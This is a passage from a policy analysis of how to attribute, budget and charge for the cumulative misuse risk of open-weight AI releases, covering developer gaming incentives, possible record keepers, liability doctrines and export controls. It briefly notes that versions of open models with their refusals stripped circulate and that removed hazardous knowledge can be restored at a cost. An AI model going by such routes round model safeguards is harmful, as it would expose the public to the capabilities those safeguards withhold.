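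Developers could also use other companies to lower their charges. Suppose D's developer has three shell companies publish copies of D. Its own Shapley share falls from 6.25 to about 2.3, and the shells owe about 6.8 between them. If the shells have no money, nobody pays that part. The record should therefore list copies under the original model, whoever publishes them.

### Waiting for someone else to publish

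In-order attribution favors the developer that releases second. Suppose two developers each have a model at 12 while C, at 9, is the most dangerous open model. The first to publish is assigned 3 units of risk and the second is assigned none. This follows from the usual reasoning about marginal risk. Tse and colleagues, for example, treat the added risk as minimal when a model only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible.

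If each unit costs $10 million, going first costs $30 million. If a month's delay costs $20 million in lost business, waiting is cheaper whenever the rival will publish within about six weeks. Both developers might wait, which would give defenders more time. But the waiting would end as soon as a developer outside the scheme published a model at 12, because everyone inside could then match it for free. The per-release limit has the same weakness, since a model at 14 that fails while C is the best open model would pass once someone else had published D.

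The Shapley value removes most of the advantage. If two models are both at 12, each has a share of 3.85, regardless of which came first. The second developer can postpone its payments by waiting, but it can't avoid its share.

The drawback of this solution is that it also assigns a share to releases that add no risk. If a fifth developer publishes a model at 6 after D, the total stays at 12, but the new model's share is 1.35. The other shares fall by the same total, 0.15 for A and 0.4 each for B, C and D. This is defensible as a division of responsibility, because the new model could have produced the first 6 units of risk by itself. But if developers are charged a fee based on their shares, it discourages releases that add no danger, such as a small model for phones.

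Exempting weaker models would bring back the incentive to wait. If developers paid nothing for models at least 2 units below the maximum, a developer with a model at 12 could wait until someone published one at 14, then release its own for free. A regulator therefore has to choose between charging for some harmless releases and letting some developers match dangerous ones for free.

### Racing for the last of a budget

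A cumulative risk budget can make developers hurry, but only if one release uses up room that another needs. Suppose the ceiling is 10 and the cumulative risk C is 9. If the most dangerous model sets the total, a first model at 10 raises C to 10 and a second model at 10 adds nothing, so both fit and nobody has to hurry. If each release adds risk of its own, for example by reaching different users, only one of two models that each add 1 unit will fit, so their developers have a reason to hurry.

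If the risk budget is first come, first served, the easiest way to claim a share of it first is to test less. A developer who spends three months on worst-case testing could lose the last of the budget to one who spends a week. Letting developers reserve a share before they test would help, as long as the reservation expires if they miss a deadline.

Announcing a budget can also lead developers to rush their releases. If releases before the starting date don't count, D's developer has a strong incentive to publish just before that date.

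Other ways of allocating the budget reduce the advantage of releasing quickly. In this invented example, 4 units remain and the risks of the four candidate models add up.

| Developer | Risk its model adds | Benefit to society | Most it can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | 3 | $60 million | $60 million |
| Start-up 1 | 2 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Start-up 2 | 2 | $30 million | $30 million |
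| University | 1 | $40 million | $5 million |

Suppose they finish in the order Start-up 2, large company, university, Start-up 1. The four methods then give these results:

| Method | Who publishes | Units used | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Start-up 2 and the university | 3 | $70 million |
| Auction | Both start-ups | 4 | $80 million |
| Equal shares of 1 unit, no trading | The university | 1 | $40 million |
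| 1 unit reserved for research, the rest auctioned | The large company and the university | 4 | $100 million |

All four methods keep the total within the budget. An auction doesn't favor faster developers, and a price on risk gives developers a reason to reduce it. A developer that can remove a unit of dangerous capability for $5 million will do so if a unit costs $15 million. But the university loses because it can't pay, and a rich company could buy units just to keep rivals out.

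Auctions also work badly when models are substitutes. The developer that buys the unit between 9 and 10 lets every rival publish at 10 for free, so each developer hopes another will buy it.

Equal shares protect small developers but leave most of the budget unused in this example. Trading could fix that if, for instance, the university kept its unit and the large company bought one from each start-up. Equal shares also reward a company for registering as two developers. Reserved allowances did best here partly because the example includes a valuable university model. In practice, someone has to decide who qualifies for them, and companies will try to present commercial releases as research.

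### Following the least careful developer

Comparing a developer's safeguards with a rival's creates the race to the bottom that Williams and colleagues describe. Once one company releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, its competitors can argue that their own stricter safeguards, which take time and money, no longer make the world much safer. If the competitors relax their safeguards, the least responsible company has in effect set the industry's standard. Williams and colleagues think this could happen quickly unless a government or regulator intervenes.

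They point out that this would be a strange argument in other fields. An aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The closest precedent they find is in biosecurity research, where the added risk of one more laboratory working with a virus may be fairly low if several already do, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

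The argument for comparison is that some protections work only if everyone adopts them. Google DeepMind makes this point in its September 2025 framework, which Williams and colleagues quote. One developer's expensive security protects the public very little if a thief can steal an equivalent model from a less secure company.

Companies also have reasons not to follow a careless rival. Williams and colleagues suggest that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that relaxing a safeguard could increase legal liability because the company had already shown that it foresaw the risk. They give the example of a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause disease. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every operator liable. A developer who relies on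 a leave-one-out charge of zero might also be held liable.

The main reply to the race-to-the-bottom argument is OpenAI's promise, in its *Preparedness Framework*, to keep its safeguards stronger than those of any rival it cites. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to letting OpenAI adjust its requirements at all. A year later, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

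The condition does prevent companies that follow it from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to one another. Suppose company X's safeguards block 95% of harmful requests and company Y's block 90%. If both follow OpenAI's rule, X can drop to 91%, but Y can't cite X to justify any drop. The lowest level in the industry stays at 90% unless a company that doesn't follow the rule releases something weaker. If that company's safeguards block only 50%, X and Y can both drop to 51% and still meet this condition, though OpenAI's separate requirement that overall risk must not rise meaningfully might stop them.

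The condition is much less useful once weights are public. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safety guardrails appeared after its release. If users can remove the refusals from both models, it makes little difference which one refused more often at first.

A developer could instead compare how hard it is to restore a dangerous ability to each model. For example, it could remove hazardous knowledge from its model and measure what an attacker would have to spend to put it back. If that costs $1,200 for a rival's model and $2,400 for its own, its safeguards are technically more protective. But an attacker would use the rival's model, or pay the extra $1,200 if the developer's was better. Meeting the condition would reduce risk only if the cost were high enough to stop serious attackers.

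Researchers have criticised such techniques for weakening useful abilities or being easy to bypass, but Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss them. Outsiders would also need the test results, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that developers may currently have little incentive to disclose how they manage these risks.

### Developers who have cited other models

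Google has justified releasing three generations of its open-weight Gemma models by citing other developers' models. *Gemma* (2024), the report on the first generation, concluded that the release would have "a negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio" because larger systems were already accessible. *Gemma 2* (2024) made a similar argument "despite advancements in capabilities", this time citing larger and more powerful open models. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) repeated that argument.

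The argument may have been right each time. If total risk depends only on the most dangerous model, a weaker one adds nothing. Google also tested Gemma 3's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and found it low. But the safety section of the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* doesn't name the larger models or compare their dangerous capabilities with Gemma 3's. Size is also an imperfect guide to added risk. Google designed Gemma 3 to run on standard hardware, so it could reach people who can't run the larger models.

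OpenAI based its decision on gpt-oss on a much more detailed comparison, but Özcan and colleagues object that the baseline kept changing and that the decision had no external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. This shows that a later developer can publish a similar model without doing the same work in public, though it doesn't show that either company waited for OpenAI.

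Thinking Machines Lab also compared Inkling with existing open models, but called evidence that a model doesn't advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient". This standard is better than Gemma's because it requires the developer to consider whether a weaker model could still reach new users or be easier to misuse.

These cases concern decisions to release a model. There is much less evidence that companies have weakened safeguards because of a rival, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced such a change under its clause. The race to the bottom in safeguards is therefore still mainly a prediction about incentives.

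### Misreporting capabilities

A developer can lower an in-order charge by understating its own model or overstating the best existing one. If D's developer reports both C and D at 11, its charge falls from 3 to zero. It can do this without inventing results, by running fewer attempts on D, giving D worse tools, or accepting a rival's marketing claims about C.

Williams and colleagues identify further errors that could help a developer justify weaker safeguards. A developer can underestimate a competitor's safeguards, because companies keep some of them confidential and a model's behaviour may not reveal measures taken before deployment. Companies may also overestimate how well their own safeguards work, and commercial pressure makes such mistakes more likely.

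A shared record is a partial check. If D's developer persuades the evaluator to raise C's score from 9 to 11, C's in-order charge rises from 3 to 5, so C's developer has a reason to object. The developer of the next model has a reason to show that D is more dangerous than reported, because a higher score for D lowers the next model's charge. These opposing interests could expose errors, but each side will also exaggerate.

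The Shapley value weakens but does not remove the incentive to overstate rivals. Reporting C at 11 instead of 9 saves D's developer 1 unit rather than 2, because the two developers share the extra steps. Understating D is just as rewarding as before, since reporting it at 10 instead of 12 saves 2 units under either method.

When the total is the score of the most dangerous model, a fixed ceiling removes the benefit of overstating rivals' scores. If the ceiling is 10, D fails with a score of 12, whatever C scores. D's developer still has a strong incentive to report D at 10, which would turn a refusal into an approval. OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss went against this incentive to understate one's own model, because only gpt-oss received the extra training.

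Audits can make false reports unprofitable if the penalty is large enough. If a false score saves a developer 3 units and auditors have a 25% chance of detecting it, the penalty has to exceed 12 units. But a fine may not be enough for open weights, because the model remains available after auditors discover the false score.

The table compares the schemes using the assumption that the most dangerous model sets the total, except where it mentions risks that add up.

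| Scheme | Splitting | Waiting | Racing | Misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-release limit | Rewards it | Rewards it | Little incentive | Rewards understating one's own model and overstating rivals |
| In-order charge | No effect | Rewards it | Discourages going first | Same incentives, though rivals have reason to object |
| Leave-one-out charge | Rewards it | An equal second model brings both charges to zero | Little incentive | Rewards understating one's own model and overstating rivals |
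| Standalone charge | Penalises it | No reduction in the charge | Little incentive | Rewards only understating one's own model |
| Shapley charge | Penalises it, but rewards bundling | Delays payment only | Little incentive | Less reward for overstating rivals |
| Budget, first come, first served | No effect | Matching an existing model is free | Rewards it if risks add up | Rewards understating one's own model |
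| Budget, auctioned | No effect | Rewards letting a rival buy first | Removes the advantage of speed | Rewards understating one's own model |
| Budget, equal shares | Rewards splitting a company | Matching an existing model is free | Removes the advantage of speed | Rewards understating one's own model |
| Safeguards tied to rivals' | Several small reductions can each pass | Rewards waiting for a careless rival | Encourages a race to the bottom | Rewards overstating rivals' capabilities and understating their safeguards |

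## Who could keep the account and enforce it

Most ways of gaming these schemes work only if nobody outside the developer checks its figures. The account therefore needs an outside organisation to record each release, estimate the total risk and publish both. Enforcement is a separate job, because an organisation can be good at testing models but have no power over the companies that release them.

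### Five possible keepers

| Keeper | Data it can obtain | What it can compel | Releases it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single developer | Everything about its own models, and its own tests of public weights | Its own decisions | Everyone else's |
| An industry body | What members agree to share, and tests of public weights | What members agree to | Non-members' |
| A national evaluator | Tests of public weights, and early access if a developer agrees | Nothing by itself | Unpublished models whose developers don't cooperate |
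| The EU AI Office | Documents and model access from developers that supply the EU | Fixes, restrictions or withdrawal, backed by fines | Copies already downloaded, and developers that can ignore a fine |
| An international panel | Published research and whatever governments volunteer | Nothing | It can record any public release but stop none |

A single developer is the weakest candidate. 观察者网 reported that DeepSeek's policy was gone from its website within a day, and a developer could withdraw the account in the same way. Williams and colleagues write that companies appear to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards, so one company's estimate of the risk from everyone's releases would deserve little trust.

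An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could pool results that companies won't publish. But its best-known members are American, and most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. If C and D came from non-members, the Forum could test them after release but couldn't stop either release. An agreement among competitors to hold back products might also break competition law, so the Forum is better suited to collecting results than to blocking releases.

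National evaluators already do part of this work by testing individual models. CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month it came out. It finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the release date CAISI gives. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the joint British and American results for Kimi K3 appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights.

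Evaluators can test open weights without anyone's permission, but only after the weights are published, when it is too late to refuse the release. While Kimi K3 was still a hosted service, its set-up limited UK AISI and CAISI to a selective set of tests. They tested the leading US closed models with system-level safeguards switched off, which requires the developer's permission.

The US government has not closed this gap. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would work with the government before releasing frontier models, with no licensing or preclearance requirement (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). The framework covers only closed models (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), though officials told companies in August that they were considering adding open ones (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026).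 By mid-October the government still hadn't published the framework (Conner, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes both banning open models and exempting them from requirements to reduce risk.

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the five. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The enforcement powers date from August 2026 and apply to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover those with systemic risk.

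A recall does little once a model's weights are public, so the Office would have to act before publication. It may be able to, because developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the Act's criterion for high-impact capabilities, which can happen before release. But the Act regulates models one at a time and sets no ceiling on their combined risk. The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary and, according to *Beyond the Binary*, encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release, since they can hardly monitor misuse afterwards.

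An international panel could not compel anyone, but more governments might believe it. The *International AI Safety Report* already draws on experts nominated by about 30 countries, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI. Governments are much further from agreeing on what to do with a panel's findings. The declaration from the Paris summit in February 2025 endorsed open-source AI without addressing the problems particular to advanced models, and its 64 signatories did not include the United States or the United Kingdom.

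### What a share is good for after release

Charging A's developer for 3 units of risk matters only if it changes something later, because the charge doesn't undo A's release. Some uses of the charge need much more precise numbers than others.

| Use | Figure it needs | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the next release | The current total and the amount the candidate adds | Exact only near the ceiling |
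| Funding defences | The total, to size the fund, and shares, to divide the bill | Rough for the fund, exact for the bill |
| Insurance or fees | Expected losses in money | Exact |
| Liability after harm | Each model's part in a particular attack | Exact, but a share of total risk doesn't supply it |
| Disclosure alone | Whether the total is rising, and roughly how fast | A trend |

Suppose the ceiling is 10 and scores can be wrong by 1 unit. An evaluator can refuse D because its true level would be at least 11. A model that scores 10.5 might really be at 9.5, so the decision depends on better tests or a rule for doubtful cases. The blog post *Responsibility follows control* accepts blocking a release only on extraordinary evidence, and only if safeguards in products and rules on their use couldn't prevent a serious danger in time, so a score slightly over the ceiling wouldn't be enough.

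Dividing a bill is harder. If the four developers must fund $120 million of defences, in-order attribution charges each of them $30 million, while the Shapley value charges A's developer $7.5 million and D's $62.5 million. If D's true level is 11 instead of 12, its developer's Shapley bill falls to about $57.3 million. A measurement error of one unit therefore changes that bill by about $5 million, enough to fund a long dispute. A government that funded the defences from taxes would need only a rough total.

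A further problem for insurers is that a catastrophe can cost more than a company owns. If a company worth $5 billion has a model with a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage, the expected damage is $5 billion a year. But the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year. Compulsory insurance or a fee could make the company take more of the damage into account. Either would require a credible estimate of that probability, and an insurer couldn't respond to the first claim by making the developer fix every copy.

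Disclosure requires the least numerical precision. If each score could be off by 1, A would lie between 2 and 4 and B between 5 and 7, so readers could tell that the total had risen without knowing either score exactly.

### Liability for an attack that used several models

Courts usually begin with but-for causation, under which a defendant caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. This is the legal counterpart of leave-one-out attribution, and it fails in the same cases. In the asbestos example, where exposure at any two of the five mines is enough, protection at one mine would not have saved the worker, so no operator counts as a cause under the but-for test. Under in-order attribution, the second mine would get all the blame, while the Shapley value would assign a fifth to each mine.

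Some legal systems drop the but-for test when several parties contribute to a harm. Williams and colleagues think this could expose developers to liability when several models contribute to harming one person, as with sexual images made without consent.

The comparison with the mines is good when criminals used several models. It is weaker when they used only D and its developer argues that they could have used C, because the worker breathed dust at all five mines but C played no part in the attack. In tort law, a second cause that never took effect usually doesn't excuse the one that did. The argument that a similar model was already available may therefore help a developer justify a release but fail in court after an attack.

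Suppose an attack costs a hospital $12 million. The available doctrines give different results depending on how the attackers used the models:

| How the attackers used the models | But-for causation | Joint and several liability | Market-share liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P found the flaw and Q exploited it, and both were essential | Both are causes | The hospital can collect $12 million from either developer | Not needed |
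| C and D each produced a working attack, and either was enough | Neither is a cause unless the court relaxes the test | Applies if the court relaxes the test | Not needed |
| They used C or D, and nobody knows which | The hospital can't prove its case against either | Possible if both developers are in court and neither can clear itself | Could divide the damages, if courts extended it to AI |

Joint and several liability means that each defendant responsible for a single, indivisible harm owes the victim the full amount. A defendant who pays can then sue the others for their shares. A court could set those shares using the Shapley value, which assigns $6 million each to P and Q. The rule protects the hospital if one developer is bankrupt or abroad. But if a judgment against P's developer is unenforceable, Q's developer pays the whole $12 million and in effect insures a company it doesn't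 control. Many US states have restricted the rule for reasons like this.

Market-share liability comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1980. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug sold to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell alleged that it caused her cancer years later. About 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each would owe damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved it couldn't have made those pills. In 1988 the same court confirmed that each company owed only its own portion.

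Investigators can face the same problem when an attacker runs a model offline. Suppose they establish that the attacker could have used only C or D against the hospital. The developers of A and B are cleared, as a DES maker would be if it had never sold the drug in that area. If people have downloaded C 750,000 times and D 250,000 times, dividing the $12 million in damages by download share leaves C's developer owing $9 million and D's owing $3 million, although D is the more dangerous model. Dividing the damages in proportion to the models' Shapley values, 3.25 for C and 6.25 for D, gives about $4.1 million and $7.9 million.

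Neither division is satisfactory. Most downloads are by harmless users, and the Shapley value measures a model's share of the total risk, not the chance that a particular gang used it. If every attacker picks the most dangerous model available, D was used in all recent attacks, yet its Shapley share is 52%.

The *Sindell* rule made sense for DES because the pills were practically identical, so a company's sales were a fair guide to the chance that it had supplied the pills that harmed a plaintiff. Open models, by contrast, differ in capability, cost and safeguards. In 2001 New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handgun makers, partly because guns are not identical products. The rule also works badly if C's developer is beyond the court's reach. The hospital would recover at most $3 million, and a court might decide that D's quarter of the market isn't substantial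 enough for the case to proceed.

Whichever doctrine applies, the hospital would first have to show that publishing the weights was negligent, or that the law treats the model as a defective product. The developer would reply that the criminals' deliberate act broke the chain of responsibility. This defence is weaker if the attack was foreseeable, and a public record of dangerous capabilities would make that easier to prove. But the record would also give developers a reason not to look for them. A legislature could counter this by treating failure to run the common tests as evidence of negligence.

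### Chinese developers and weights that cross borders

Suppose American companies released A and B, and Chinese companies released C and D. A US ban on releases by American companies would have left the total at 12, and a Chinese ban on releases by Chinese companies would have left it at 6. Bringing it to zero would have required both bans.

US export controls have mostly applied to closed models. *The open-weight paradox* describes a January 2025 rule that covered certain closed weights but excluded published ones. The government never enforced it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Lawfare describes the licence requirement as the first US export control on an AI model itself, and reports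 that Z.AI responded almost at once by releasing GLM-5.2 and advertising access without borders. The government lifted the controls about three weeks later, according to *The crypto wars are back this time over ai models*, a blog post by the security company Corgea.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, September 2026) concludes that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The most promising is computing power, since a developer needs it before there are any weights to copy. A November rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries of concern. The rule is meant to stop those companies from training advanced models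 on advanced US chips.

Such a rule could delay a successor to D, but it does nothing about D itself. It could even encourage open releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that Chinese start-ups short of chips struggle to serve customers while training their next models. Publishing the weights eases that shortage by letting customers run the models on their own hardware.

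Controls on the weights themselves look less promising. Just Security expects partial limits on open models to be easy to get around and recommends choosing how to release each model according to its risk. A US licensing scheme might also face a constitutional challenge. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any such scheme should include free-speech protections either way.

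Washington's other options mainly affect who uses Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the voluntary framework expressly leaves open models unrestricted after release, and that officials are negotiating the use of Chinese models separately. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) notes that by October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions. In November it was considering making US companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Disclosure might persuade a bank to switch suppliers, but it wouldn't affect a criminal, so the total misuse risk would hardly change.

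The Chinese government has the most direct power over the leading open models. Webster is confident that it could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech called for openness but also security and controllability, and Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them.

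He doubts that fear of dissidents would prompt a crackdown, because online identity checks and surveillance already make it hard for them to organise at scale. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. He was writing in mid-August, before the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights, so his inference doesn't account for the largest recorded jump in the cyber capability of open-weight models. If he is right, Beijing might tolerate a model that mainly endangers hospitals in other countries, which would limit how far others could rely on it.

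### The least demanding version

A useful account could start without a ceiling, a fee or a new law. It would consist of a published record, common tests and a scheduled review of the total:

1. The keeper opens an entry for every open release that might raise the maximum in some area of risk. The entry gives the date, the scores, who tested the model and how hard they tried to find its worst-case capability.
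2. Evaluators run the same tests with the same effort within 30 days of release. CAISI's 22 days for GLM-5.2 suggest that this is realistic.
3. Every three months, the keeper compares the total with an estimate for the no-open-release world, and publishes the trend and the reasons for any change.
4. A named official in each participating government replies in writing and says what, if anything, the government will do.

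The interval between reviews matters because releases come quickly. Developers released or announced GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 between mid-June and mid-August 2026, so a yearly review might have covered all three after the fact. Concordia AI and Z.AI have endorsed periodic review but set no interval. In the running example, a review after C but before D would show a rise from 3 to 6 to 9, and that another equal step would pass 10. D's developer could still act on that warning.

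Publishing the record carries its own risk, because poorly informed attackers would learn from a public ranking which model to download. The keeper could publish broad bands instead of scores, which would still show a trend, and share detailed biology results only with governments and vetted researchers.

The British and American institutes are best placed to start the account. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open model at its release, and it planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis. This is close to the first two steps. The institutes would still have to add comparable biology tests, commit to dates and estimate the total.

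CAISI would be an awkward sole keeper because it is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls aimed at Chinese companies. Those companies could reasonably suspect that a high score would lead to restrictions. AISI could keep the record instead, and CAISI and Concordia AI could contribute results. Concordia AI has already assessed a DeepSeek model and written a framework with Z.AI, so Chinese developers may be more willing to give it access to models before release.

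*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, published in February 2026, distinguishes problems on which experts lack a scientific consensus from those where they agree but organisations haven't acted. Keeping the record and running the cyber tests seem to be mostly problems of the second kind, since the institutes have already run such tests on successive models. Experts still lack a consensus on how to convert scores into expected harm. The keeper could therefore publish capability trends now and give the total as a wide range until there is an accepted method for narrowing it.
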